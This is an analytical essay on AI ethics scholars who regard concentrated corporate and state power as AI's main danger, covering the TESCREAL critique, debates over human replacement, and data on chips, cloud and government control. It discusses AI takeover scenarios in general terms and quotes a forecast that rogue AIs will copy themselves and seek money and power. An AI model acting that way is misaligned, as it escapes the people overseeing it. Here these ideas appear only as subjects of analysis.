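# AI ethics scholars who see concentrated human power as the main danger of AI

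## Who the critics are and what they claim

The field of artificial intelligence (AI) ethics studies what AI systems do to people and who should answer for it. A number of its scholars think the main danger of AI is the power it gives to the companies and states that control it. The best known are the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, the researcher and labor organizer Meredith Whittaker, and the philosopher Émile Torres. Many AI safety researchers instead fear an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human affairs against people's will. The critics think warnings of a takeover draw attention away from the power of companies and states. Torres also objects to the idea, which has some following in Silicon Valley, that it would be acceptable for AI or radically altered descendants of human beings to replace humanity.

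Their careers explain much of their view. Gebru and Whittaker fell out with Google, and Torres left the movement that made human extinction risk a field of study.

### Gebru, Whittaker and Google

Gebru grew up in Addis Ababa, the daughter of Eritrean parents, and received political asylum in the United States as a teenager. She earned a doctorate at Stanford in computer vision, the branch of AI that deals with images. With Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she showed that commercial face-analysis software made far more mistakes on Black women than on white men. She joined Google in 2018 and led its ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell.

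In 2020 Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and four colleagues wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, published in 2021, about large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. They argued that the race to build ever larger models caused problems that the builders were not accounting for. Training took a great deal of energy and money. Much of the text came from the internet, so the models absorbed its prejudices, and there was too much text for anyone to inspect. They also argued that a model strings words together from statistical patterns without understanding them, which is why the title compares it to a parrot ("stochastic" means random). Readers take fluent text for a sign of understanding, which makes such a system useful for spreading disinformation. Gebru still criticizes the data.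 In an interview for Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026), she said that the internet "represents hegemonic views" and called even Wikipedia overwhelmingly Western and male.

Five of the six co-authors worked at Google. Managers there told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google employees' names off it. She wrote that she would remove her name if the company told her who had reviewed the paper and how, and set up a more open review process. Otherwise, she would agree on a date to leave. In December 2020, Google ended her employment immediately and said it was accepting her resignation. Gebru says the company fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, told staff that the paper ignored too much recent work on reducing bias and energy use. About 2,700 Google employees and more than 4,300 outside supporters signed a letter of protest.

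Whichever account of the resignation is right, a company had decided whether its staff could publish criticism of a technology it was building. Gebru responded by founding the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in December 2021. It studies the effects of AI on marginalized groups and does not belong to any technology company. Interviewed by Satyanarayana (2026) in *Timnit Gebru*, she called her field "corporate-driven and sloppy" and said that the first thing American science needs is funding that does not come from corporations or the military. She gave Te Hiku Media as an example of the alternative. It is a small company in New Zealand that builds tools for reviving languages and runs them on its own computers instead of renting Google's or Amazon's. In September 2026 Gebru won a Right Livelihood Award, often called the alternative Nobel Prize, "for challenging concentrated power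 in artificial intelligence", according to the citation reprinted by betterworld.info.

Whittaker left Google in 2019, the year before Gebru did. From 2017 she had organized employees against Project Maven, a contract under which Google built machine vision for US military drones. In a 2023 Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI's biggest risk isn't 'consciousness'*, she said she had expected the company to push her out once the protest threatened its revenue, and that it did. Google maintains that she chose to leave. Whittaker co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the social consequences of AI, and is now president of Signal, the encrypted messaging service. She concludes from her experience at Google that a company cannot build what its employees jointly refuse to build.

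Bender has stayed a close ally of Gebru's. So has the sociologist Alex Hanna, who left Google to join DAIR.

### Torres and the movement they left

Torres, who uses they/them pronouns, writes in *The Media Is Failing Us* (2026) that from 2009 to 2019 they were "an active member" of the movement they now attack. They also cite a 2023 survey that ranked them sixth among researchers by number of publications on existential risk. In *Humor and Dread* (2026), Torres announced that they were in talks that October with about fifteen academics and activists about founding an institute to oppose the movement.

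The movement is loose, and some of its terms need defining. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond the limits of human biology. Many transhumanists look forward to posthumans, biological or digital beings that descend from or succeed humans and differ from them radically. Members of the effective altruism movement use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Some of them came to accept longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority because so many people may live then.

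In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" for the threat of human extinction or of any other event that would permanently destroy humanity's long-term potential, even if people survived it. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, interprets Bostrom's "potential" as a utopia of digital posthumans spread across the universe, and concludes that never building the necessary technology would itself count as an existential catastrophe. In everyday debate, many people use "existential risk" to mean only the risk that everyone dies.

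Gebru and Torres named this family of ideas TESCREAL, after the initials of transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism are smaller futurist movements, and Rationalism is a community devoted to better reasoning. In a 2024 paper, they traced the pursuit of artificial general intelligence to these ideas.

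### Three claims

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a system meant to match or exceed humans at most mental tasks, though definitions vary. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's introduction to AI as an extinction threat, defines superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities, including economic, scientific and military ones. Torres and many others call it ASI, for artificial superintelligence. An AI takeover would presumably require a system with roughly those abilities, or a great many less capable systems acting together. The AI would not need to be conscious or malicious.

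The critics' position breaks down into these claims:

1. The main danger of AI is the power it gives to the companies and states that control it.
2. Warnings of a takeover draw attention and effort away from present harms and from those who control AI. (This is the distraction claim.)
3. Replacing humanity, whether with AI or with posthumans, is unacceptable.

Whittaker and Gebru both see concentrated human power as the main danger of AI. Whittaker's central concern is that a handful of corporations choose which systems get built, what they do and whom they serve. Torres has also argued that the race to AGI concentrates power and harms marginalized groups, but in recent writing describes the TESCREAL worldview itself as the gravest danger. Torres cares so much about power because of what the people who have it want to do with it.

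All three make some version of the distraction claim, but their versions differ. Whittaker gave hers in the week that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, left Google to warn that AI might destroy humanity. She told Fast Company that such scenarios concern something "largely kind of made up" and distract from real problems that are much harder to solve. Hinton had said that Gebru's concerns were less "existentially serious" than his own. Whittaker replied that present harms fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, for whom they are already existential. She was using the word in its ordinary sense, to describe a threat to a person's existence, while Hinton meant a threat to the species.

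Gebru goes further and says that the warnings serve the people who issue them. In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, she told Duran (2026) that their coded message is that the machine will bring utopia if the right people control it and the apocalypse if anybody else does. On this account, the companies advertise their products each time they warn of danger. She told Democracy Now! in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026) that AI executives market faulty systems as superintelligent while they lobby to police themselves and so escape liability under existing law. She calls this regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Bender similarly told the BBC that the companies' alarms were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as reported in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty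 Associate says* (2026).

Torres accepts that the feared catastrophe could happen, but complains that the companies warn the public only that everyone will die if superintelligence is "misaligned", meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Torres expects the human species to die out even if the makers get exactly what they intend.

Torres is the main critic who objects to replacing humanity. The most obvious target of this objection is AI successionism, the view that AI is humanity's rightful heir and should take over even if humans die out. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, Torres (2026) argues that this target is too narrow, because many people in the movement reject a handover to alien machines but want successors who are transformed versions of themselves, with minds uploaded to computers. Torres counts that as the end of the species too. Gebru co-wrote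 the joint paper, but her own interviews focus on corporate power and inflated claims about AI. Whittaker's argument does not depend on claims about posthumans.

A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others. Power over AI could be dangerously concentrated and a takeover could still be likely, in which case the warnings would be timely no matter who profited from them. Researchers can check the claim about power against ownership records, contracts and laws. They could also measure whether takeover warnings distract the people who hear them. The objection to replacement is a moral judgment, which counts and experiments can't settle.

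### Where Gebru and Torres disagree

Gebru and Torres have written together and they name the same opponents. On whether superintelligence could wipe out humanity, they disagree.

Gebru sees no reason to fear a godlike AI. She told Duran in November 2026 that she spends her time telling reporters that "magical machine gods don't exist". When they ask how she knows, she says that she is the wrong person to ask. She seems to mean that the burden of proof falls on those who say such a machine is coming. She also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. Gebru still considers the attempt to build AGI unsafe in itself, but the harm she has in mind comes from unreliable systems and the people who deploy them.

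In the same week, Torres wrote in *The Media Is Failing Us* that if the companies succeed in building superintelligence that fits the TESCREAL worldview, "the likely outcome will be the extinction of our species". Torres also takes seriously the danger if the companies fail. In 2022 they wrote an opinion article for The Washington Post about how AI could wipe out humanity by accident. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei's "Age of Miracles" Is a Death Trap*, quotes a forecast by Joshua Achiam, a former OpenAI employee, that rogue AIs will copy themselves and try to get money and power. Torres then suggests that a run of outages in American email, air traffic and banking that month might be a preview. The link to the outages is a guess, but it shows that Torres does not dismiss rogue AI as fantasy.

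Torres's argument about extinction fails if superintelligence is impossible, but Gebru's argument about power would still hold, since people can raise money, win contracts and shape laws by promising superintelligence even if it can never be built. Her dismissal of an AI takeover could more easily prove wrong, because it depends on what AI systems turn out to be able to do.

### Rule by AI, or rule by people who own AI

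*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) warns against sorting everyone into an "ethics" camp and an "alignment" camp (alignment being the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend). Both groups distrust the companies and want regulation, but the paper finds one disagreement that helps explain many others. Alignment researchers generally expect that continued progress will make it possible to build autonomous systems that nobody can control. AI ethics researchers put the chance of this in the foreseeable future at close to zero. The division is rough, since Torres shares the ethicists' politics and much of the alignment camp's alarm.

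If takeover really is that unlikely, there is not much to compare. The harder question, if both dangers are real possibilities, is whether rule by AI would be worse than people using AI for total control. Total control can mean that a company, a government or a small group uses AI to watch, produce and enforce so thoroughly that nobody else could remove it.

Bensinger and colleagues expect that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue the wrong goals and cause human extinction. Who owned the system would then make little difference, because the owners would die too. Whittaker thinks hypothetical superintelligence matters less than existing AI systems, which already have owners whom people can identify and resist.

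The comparison depends on how likely each outcome is and how bad it would be. Extinction is permanent. Human tyrannies so far have depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse to go on, a power Whittaker used at Google. It is unclear how much of that dependence would remain if AI did the work. People who agree on every probability could still rank the dangers differently because their values differ. Bristow and colleagues describe alignment research as mostly utilitarian, concerned with the greatest number of people including those not yet born, and AI ethics as giving priority to those who bear the heaviest burdens now.

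Torres would probably refuse to choose between concentrated power and human extinction as the main danger. If a few people built a superintelligence that obeyed them perfectly, and they wanted a posthuman successor to the human race, they would have total control over everyone else, and on Torres's account humanity would still come to an end.

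## The TESCREAL paper and the objection to replacing humans

Torres's fear of an obedient superintelligence depends on what its owners would want from it. The evidence for what they would want comes mostly from manifestos, interviews and posts by people who founded or funded AI companies. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, published in *First Monday* in April 2024, Gebru and Torres traced the drive to build AGI to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. According to a summary by Jaiswal (2025), also titled *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they drew on the writings of leading figures in the field, investigative reporting on who financed what, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

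### From eugenics to AGI

Eugenics is the attempt to improve the human population by controlling heredity. Gebru and Torres divide its history into two waves. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters encouraged people with traits they admired to have more children, and tried to stop people they considered unfit from having any. This would have taken generations to work. The second came in the 1990s, after genetic engineering had made it conceivable to alter people within a single generation. Its supporters wanted to let individuals and parents decide whether to make such changes.

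Transhumanism connects the two. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularized the word in 1957, was a prominent eugenicist. In Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public conversation with Gebru, Torres said that eugenicists who hoped to breed the best possible human beings came to ask why they should stop at human beings.

Torres called transhumanism the backbone of the bundle. Extropianism was its first organized form, centered on the Extropy Institute in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect an AI to improve itself repeatedly until it far surpasses people. Cosmists want to spread through space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalism developed around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, and effective altruists apply its habit of calculation to morality. Longtermists include the people who could exist in the far future in that calculation. By one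 estimate the reachable universe could hold 10^58 future people, a number so large that the 1.3 billion people now living in multidimensional poverty count for almost nothing in comparison.

Gebru and Torres first used the acronym as shorthand, because they found it unmanageable to list every ideology after each person's name. But they also argue that the seven belong together, partly because the same people were involved in several of them. Nick Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who took part in the Extropian movement and later helped found longtermism, and his institute shared offices with the main effective altruist organization. They say all seven ideologies promise utopia and warn of apocalypse. They also find the prejudices of the old eugenics among the ideologies' followers, such as a preoccupation with IQ and approving citations of Charles Murray, known for his claims about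 race and intelligence. They point as well to the movement's influence, funded in part by tens of billions of dollars from technology billionaires.

The evidence of prejudice is the weakest of these. Torres told Gebru that once you start looking for discriminatory attitudes, "they sort of pop up everywhere". A search like that can show that some prominent members hold such attitudes, but not how common the attitudes are, because nobody counted the members who don't hold them.

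The links to the companies are easier to check. Gebru told Truthdig that DeepMind set out explicitly to build AGI, with early money from Elon Musk and Peter Thiel, and that Musk and others created OpenAI in response to Google's purchase of DeepMind. She said some of OpenAI's staff then left to found Anthropic, which received hundreds of millions of dollars from effective altruists, much of it from the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried. *TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry by Torres, dates the movement's enormous influence in Silicon Valley to about 2015. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* (Thomas, 2025) likewise describes a technological utopianism that now has great influence in the industry and the US government.

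These connections explain much of why anyone founded an AGI company around 2010, when people who talked about superintelligence were on the fringe of the field. They explain less about the race today, since investors now have ordinary financial reasons to join it. Gebru and Torres acknowledge that many people working on AGI do not notice how close they are to these ideas. They still hold that the ideas drive the race, but shared members and donors are not enough evidence to settle that causal claim.

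### Systems with no defined task

Gebru and Torres also make an argument that does not depend on the history. Engineers normally specify what a system is for and the conditions it should work under, then test whether it does. But AGI is supposed to do anything. They argue that nobody can write down everything it should and should not do, so nobody can design tests that would show it is safe. They advise researchers to build systems with defined tasks instead.

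Their premise matches engineering practice. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines functional safety as reliable performance in a system's intended environment. A forum post, *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, gives the example of a metal rod with a rated weight limit. Language models have no comparable rating. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that researchers do not agree on what AGI is.

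The argument shows that no one can certify a general system for every use, but testing can still be useful. Developers can test the system for a particular use, or check whether it will help someone make a weapon, whatever the system was built for. Those tests can reveal dangers, though they can't rule out the ones nobody thought to look for.

A defined task lets outsiders measure a system's failures, as Gebru did with face-analysis software, but it does not make the system harmless. The drone vision that Whittaker fought at Google had a narrow purpose too. The advice to build systems for defined tasks also has support among people whom Gebru criticizes. Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute organized the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, gave a talk in 2024 titled "Why We Should Build Tool AI, Not AGI".

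### Is there really a bundle?

Brennan criticizes the label in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay for the magazine Asterisk, but finds some use in it. Brennan points out that Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen thinks delaying it will lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are nothing special and that intelligences descended from humanity should spread across the stars. A name for these shared assumptions is helpful, just as a medieval peasant listening to Republicans and Democrats would need the term "liberal democracy" to describe what they have in common.

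Brennan objects that Torres treats the assumptions behind a debate as the beliefs of everyone who takes part. An effective altruist can worry about advanced AI without wanting anyone to become posthuman. Torres also emphasizes disturbing thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's argument that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to give an unfathomable number of people a speck in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophers argue about repugnant cases all the time, and that Torres has found little evidence of effective altruists acting on them. The effective altruist career advisers at 80,000 Hours consistently tell people not to take harmful jobs.

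Torres argued in Truthdig that there is still reason to worry, because several past utopian movements turned violent after combining a vision of paradise with the belief that the ends justify the means. That history is a reason to watch a movement that is gaining power, but it is little evidence of how likely this one is to become violent.

Brennan also accuses Torres of rejecting technology altogether, quoting a call "to slow down or completely halt further technological innovation". Brennan argues that premature babies on ventilators would not survive in Torres's ideal world. But in Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Torres presented criticism as a way to help realize the benefits of technology, which is hard to reconcile with a complete halt. Torres could also be right about who holds the TESCREAL vision even if wrong about what should replace it.

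James Hughes and Eli Sennesh criticize the TESCREAL label from the left. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and has long argued for a democratic transhumanism in which everyone has access to enhancement. Their 2023 essay, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, called the critique a conspiracy theory and defended a left-wing tradition of futurist thought. They discussed the limits of "bourgeois futurism" and possible alternatives in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). The conspiracy charge goes too far, since Gebru and Torres rely on public writings and donations. But Hughes himself is a good counterexample, because he shares the intellectual ancestry that the label describes and wants something quite different from what Musk wants.

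Torres has replied that the movement's factions disagree mainly about whether AGI will kill everyone. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* highlights Torres's line about effective altruists and the "accelerationists" who want to build AI as fast as possible: "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical". Some people have adopted the label. *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* (Torres, 2023) notes that Andreessen's Twitter profile once described him as a "TESCREAList".

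More recently, Torres has defined TESCREAL as "just a name for the dominant, orthodox Silicon Valley worldview". This makes the label easier to defend but less informative. If a TESCREAList is anyone who accepts Silicon Valley's dominant worldview, then TESCREALists dominate Silicon Valley by definition, and we can no longer infer from the word which of the seven ideologies a person holds.

Even if the TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics, an idea's origins count against it only if whatever was wrong at the start has survived. Galton also pioneered the statistical idea of correlation, and nobody suspects today's statisticians of eugenics for that reason. Some of what was wrong arguably has survived, in texts that rank beings by intelligence and look forward to superior ones taking charge, but those texts would be objectionable whatever their origins. The same method can also be used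 against the critics. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, traces their talk of secular religion to theological arguments of the early and middle twentieth century.

### Extinction with and without successors

Torres's objection to replacing humanity does not depend on the history. It starts from a distinction in the 2024 book *Human Extinction* between terminal extinction, in which our species disappears forever, and final extinction, in which it disappears forever and leaves no successors. If digital posthumans flourished after the last human died, humanity would have undergone terminal extinction but not final extinction.

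Many philosophers don't call that outcome human extinction. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, quotes Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". The longtermists Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill similarly count as human any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. On such definitions, a superintelligence could kill everyone alive and "humanity" would survive. Two people can therefore agree that we must prevent human extinction while one hopes for a future the other would find repugnant. This may be Torres's most useful point, and anyone can confirm it by reading the definitions.

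Torres uses the term "pro-extinctionism" for the view that our species should disappear, with or without successors. The term covers both AI successionists and people who want to become the successors themselves. Torres divides the program into two steps, first creating or becoming posthumans and then letting the posthumans replace humanity. In Torres's terms, people who accept only the first step hold the coexistence view, and those who accept both steps hold the replacement view.

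Torres extends the charge to AI safety "as traditionally conceived". On Torres's reading, Bostrom counts failing to reach a posthuman future as an existential catastrophe, so aligning superintelligence to prevent existential catastrophe means bringing that future about. This follows for researchers who accept both Bostrom's definition and Torres's reading of it, but not for the many who simply want AI to do what people intend, or who want everyone to stay alive.

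### Would posthumans keep humans around?

Torres thinks the coexistence view is "totally implausible". Torres argues that once posthumans ran the economy, science and politics, humans would serve no purpose but would still use land, energy and materials that posthumans could use for other things. Torres sees no reason why posthumans would tolerate that for more than a moment.

Posthumans might tolerate humans because they cared about them. People look after relatives who will never work again, and they protect animals that earn nobody any money. Posthumans who had once been human might keep such attachments. They might also need very little of what humans have. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's output, so a civilization that ran on whole stars would lose very little by leaving that energy to humans.

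But humans have wiped out many other species without hating any of them, just because we wanted the land. A few posthumans with no sentimental feelings might be enough to do the same to us, unless the rest stopped them. Posthumans would also begin on Earth, where competition for resources would be most intense before they spread elsewhere.

Torres's position here is somewhat ironic. In the 2025 bioethics paper, Torres was "quite skeptical" of the argument that superintelligence would kill everyone, which assumes that an AI with almost any goal would seek more resources and take ours. The case against coexistence makes much the same assumption about posthumans. Both dangers are serious, but neither argument makes the outcome obvious. Coexistence would require laws or loyalties that kept protecting people from far more powerful beings. Nobody has shown how to create these, or that it can't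 be done.

If coexistence would fail, someone who sincerely wants it is mistaken about the consequences but does not want humans to die out. Torres often fails to distinguish this mistake from a wish for human extinction.

### What the technologists said

In October 2026 Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that machines should replace our species, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. That reading is fair, because a bootloader has nothing left to do once the system is running, though Musk did not say that humans should die.

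Sam Altman used the same metaphor in a 2017 blog post, *The Merge*, for the outcome he hoped to avoid. Humanity could be the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and fade away, or it could work out how to merge with machines, which he called "probably our best-case scenario". Torres says Altman argues that merging is the only way to survive, which is a stronger claim than Altman made. Torres also mentions that Altman signed up with Nectome, a company that hoped to preserve brains for later uploading. Altman did pay a refundable deposit to join its waiting list. This is all good evidence that Altman is a transhumanist, but poor evidence that he wants anyone who declines to merge to disappear.

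Torres has less evidence against Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Torres quotes him as writing that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations". Amodei was discussing what could go wrong, and he warned of the risks of uploading in the same sentence. Torres concedes that Amodei would probably never say publicly that our species should die out, but infers that it would die out because of what posthumans would do.

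In June 2025 Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked Peter Thiel whether the human race should survive. Thiel hesitated so long that Douthat remarked on it, then said yes and talked about transforming the human body into an immortal one.

Yudkowsky is the hardest to classify. Torres quotes part of a question in which Yudkowsky wonders whether people are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Elsewhere, Torres has quoted a clearer statement from a 2025 interview, in which Yudkowsky said he would sacrifice all of humanity if that were the only reliable way to bring about superintelligences that cared about one another and enjoyed life. So he accepts replacement in principle, but he does not think today's AI would meet his condition. He campaigns to stop companies from building superintelligence because he expects it to kill everyone.

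### Choosing for oneself and choosing for everyone

Transhumanists answer that enhancement would be voluntary. This separates their "liberal eugenics" from the old kind, in which governments decided who could have children. Nobody would have to upload their mind, and people who wanted to stay human could do so.

Torres told Truthdig that a liberal eugenics program would in practice restrict freedom. This could happen through competition. If enhanced workers took the good jobs and enhanced children took the places at good schools, parents who refused enhancement would be choosing poverty for their families. Societies could reduce that pressure with money and laws, but only while unenhanced people still had enough power to get such laws passed.

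Torres's own ethics makes consent even more important. The bioethics paper separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct, and sorts views of extinction by what their holders consider bad. If a catastrophe kills more and more people, everyone but a few extremists agrees that it gets worse with each death. People who hold "further-loss" views think it suddenly becomes much worse when the last person dies, because the whole human future is gone. Pro-extinctionists think the resulting state is an improvement. People who hold "equivalence" views think the last death adds no special harm beyond the suffering and the lives cut short.

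Torres is "with some qualifications, an equivalence theorist". If everyone freely decided not to have children and humanity faded away, equivalence theorists would see nothing bad in the outcome. Torres would still try hard to prevent an extinction that killed people.

This makes the objection to replacement harder to defend. If everybody freely chose to become posthuman, and nobody suffered or died early as a result, then on a strict equivalence view the end of our species would be no worse than if it had died out through childlessness. Torres could answer that uploading a mind kills the original person, or could appeal to a further-loss view, the "humanism" for which the paper expresses some sympathy. Otherwise the objection has to be that in reality not everyone would choose to become posthuman, and that a few people would choose for the rest.

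This is also the best part of Torres's case against handing power to benevolent AI. Torres describes the good future in *AI 2040*, a scenario co-written by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, as one where people willingly give all power to trustworthy, "virtuous" superintelligences that create a utopia for them. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped lay out the scenario's "Plan A", wants to give scientists time to solve alignment. He thinks banning smarter-than-human AI forever would condemn us to "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave".

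Torres objects that the AIs would be building a future for people rather than with them. Torres claims that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people do not want AI to take over. This claim is rhetorical and not based on a survey, and some people clearly do want AI to take over. Torres also suggests that an attempted takeover might start a war, but presents this as a hypothesis and personally advocates only debate and persuasion.

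But one can object without demanding unanimity. People who dislike uploading can decline to do it, but nobody can opt out of a world government run by AI. If that government turned out badly, the people who had agreed to it might have no way to take the power back. A majority vote would make the handover more legitimate, but it wouldn't solve either problem.

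## Company and government records on who controls AI

Whether a few people could make decisions for everyone else depends on how much of AI they control. Whittaker gives the most developed account of how companies came to control AI, and readers can easily check much of that account against market data, securities filings and government contracts.

### How one advantage leads to the next

Whittaker (2021), in *The Steep Cost of Capture*, argued that the celebrated advances in AI of the previous decade came from more data and computing power, not fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Around 2012, researchers found that existing methods worked much better with far more of both. A few large technology companies already had plenty, because they had collected data to sell advertising and built data centers to run their online services. As other institutions come to rely on AI, they hand power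 to these companies.

Whittaker also argued that the companies shape what the public knows about AI, because researchers need their resources. She compared this to the Cold War, when the US military influenced what universities studied and scientists who dissented suffered for it. *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) reports that about 70% of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21% in 2004. Companies built 96% of the largest models in 2021, up from 11% in 2010. These figures can't show whether companies suppress unwelcome findings, so Whittaker has to rely on individual cases such as Gebru's as evidence of that.

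Whittaker understates the scientific progress behind AI. The transformer, the design used in today's language models, was a real advance in 2017, though its inventors worked at Google, which fits her point about who does the research. She also overstates the role of surveillance. Belshaw, in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, quotes her as saying that the companies train AI on "data that was gathered through surveillance". That fairly describes the models that choose Facebook's ads, but language models learned mostly from public text. An interview with Whittaker in the Malay Mail mentions Wikipedia, patent databases and World of Warcraft forums. Companies took this text without asking its writers, but they didn't need a surveillance business to get it, and OpenAI had none when it trained GPT-3.

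*Artificial Power* (2025), a report by the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded, puts more weight on cloud computing. Developers of large models need more computing power than they own, so they make deals with cloud companies, which rent out the computers in their data centers. The main example in its second chapter, *Heads I Win, Tails You Lose*, is Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft supplied cheap computing power, and in return OpenAI committed to spend billions on Microsoft's cloud and promised Microsoft 20% of its revenue. Microsoft could also sell AI features to offices that already used its software. But Microsoft depended on OpenAI too, because OpenAI's board could trigger a clause that cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most advanced technology. The companies have since renegotiated.

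Google similarly put its Gemini model into its search engine. A US court had ruled in 2024 that Google held an illegal monopoly in search. When Judge Amit Mehta chose the remedies in September 2025, he barred exclusive deals to distribute Gemini, which suggests he shared AI Now's worry. But he let Google keep its Chrome browser, partly because chatbots had begun to compete with search.

### Chips, cloud computing and spending commitments

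Chips are the most concentrated part of the AI business. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Nvidia's chips made up over 60% of the world's AI computing power, and that Google's and Amazon's made up much of the rest. In November 2026, Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* that Nvidia's quarterly revenue was $115.8 billion. About 93% of it came from data centers.

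Amazon, Microsoft and Google lead the cloud computing market. According to Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025), they together took 61% of worldwide spending in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives Synergy's figures for the third quarter of 2026 as 26% for Amazon, 19% for Microsoft and 16% for Google, or 61% together. Total quarterly spending had grown from $107 billion to $168 billion in a year, so the three companies took in about $35 billion more despite their slightly smaller share.

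Antitrust authorities often measure concentration by adding up the squares of companies' market shares. The cloud market scores about 1,350 on Synergy's figures, well below the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the 2023 US merger guidelines. Some of the new competition comes from AI developers. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has 3% of the market and Anthropic has 2%, and neither had been in the top ten before. Their arrival makes the cloud market less concentrated, but it also means more companies own everything from the data center to the chatbot.

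Anthropic is also an enormous customer. Its November 2026 securities filing disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about thirteen years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Very few organizations could find suppliers willing to accept commitments that large relative to their revenue.

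AI Now wrote in 2025 that no profitable uses of AI existed or were "even on the horizon". This was wrong, as Anthropic made an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026, before returning to a loss. The mistake does little to weaken the argument about concentrated power, because a company that makes money from AI is harder to dislodge than one that depends on investors.

### Governments as customers and gatekeepers

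AI Now considers immigration enforcement the clearest case of coercive AI. In April 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement agreed to pay the data-analysis company Palantir about $30 million for a system called ImmigrationOS, as Wired reported that month. The system was to help the agency choose whom to deport and track who left the country voluntarily. The agency did not open the contract to other bidders, arguing that Palantir already knew its operations after more than a decade of work and that nobody else could deliver a prototype in time. Whittaker's account predicts this kind of dependence, here with a government as the customer. The contract is good evidence of what the agency wanted, but not of how well the system works.

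In June 2026 the US government showed that it could also give the companies orders. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a June executive order asked developers to let the government examine top models up to 30 days before release. The arrangement was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what American companies may supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare calls this a de facto licensing system.

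For nineteen days Anthropic owned two models that it could not offer to its customers. Whittaker has said that a handful of companies have "arguably more power than many nation states". That may be true of many states, but evidently not of the United States. The critics' claim covers governments as well as companies, so the episode supports it. It also shows that a company can own an AI without controlling it, even when the AI follows its instructions exactly.

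### Models that anyone can download

The price of AI is probably the best evidence against Whittaker's account. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. Anyone can also download the trained parameters of capable open-weight models. The Chinese company Moonshot released the parameters of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, and by December the model led the open-weight models in an independent ranking that Sebastian Raschka cites in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. According to The Record, two US House committee chairs complained in November that American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to customize and good. A business that runs such a model on its own computers doesn't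 need Google's or OpenAI's permission, and the Commerce Department could not have made Moonshot withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

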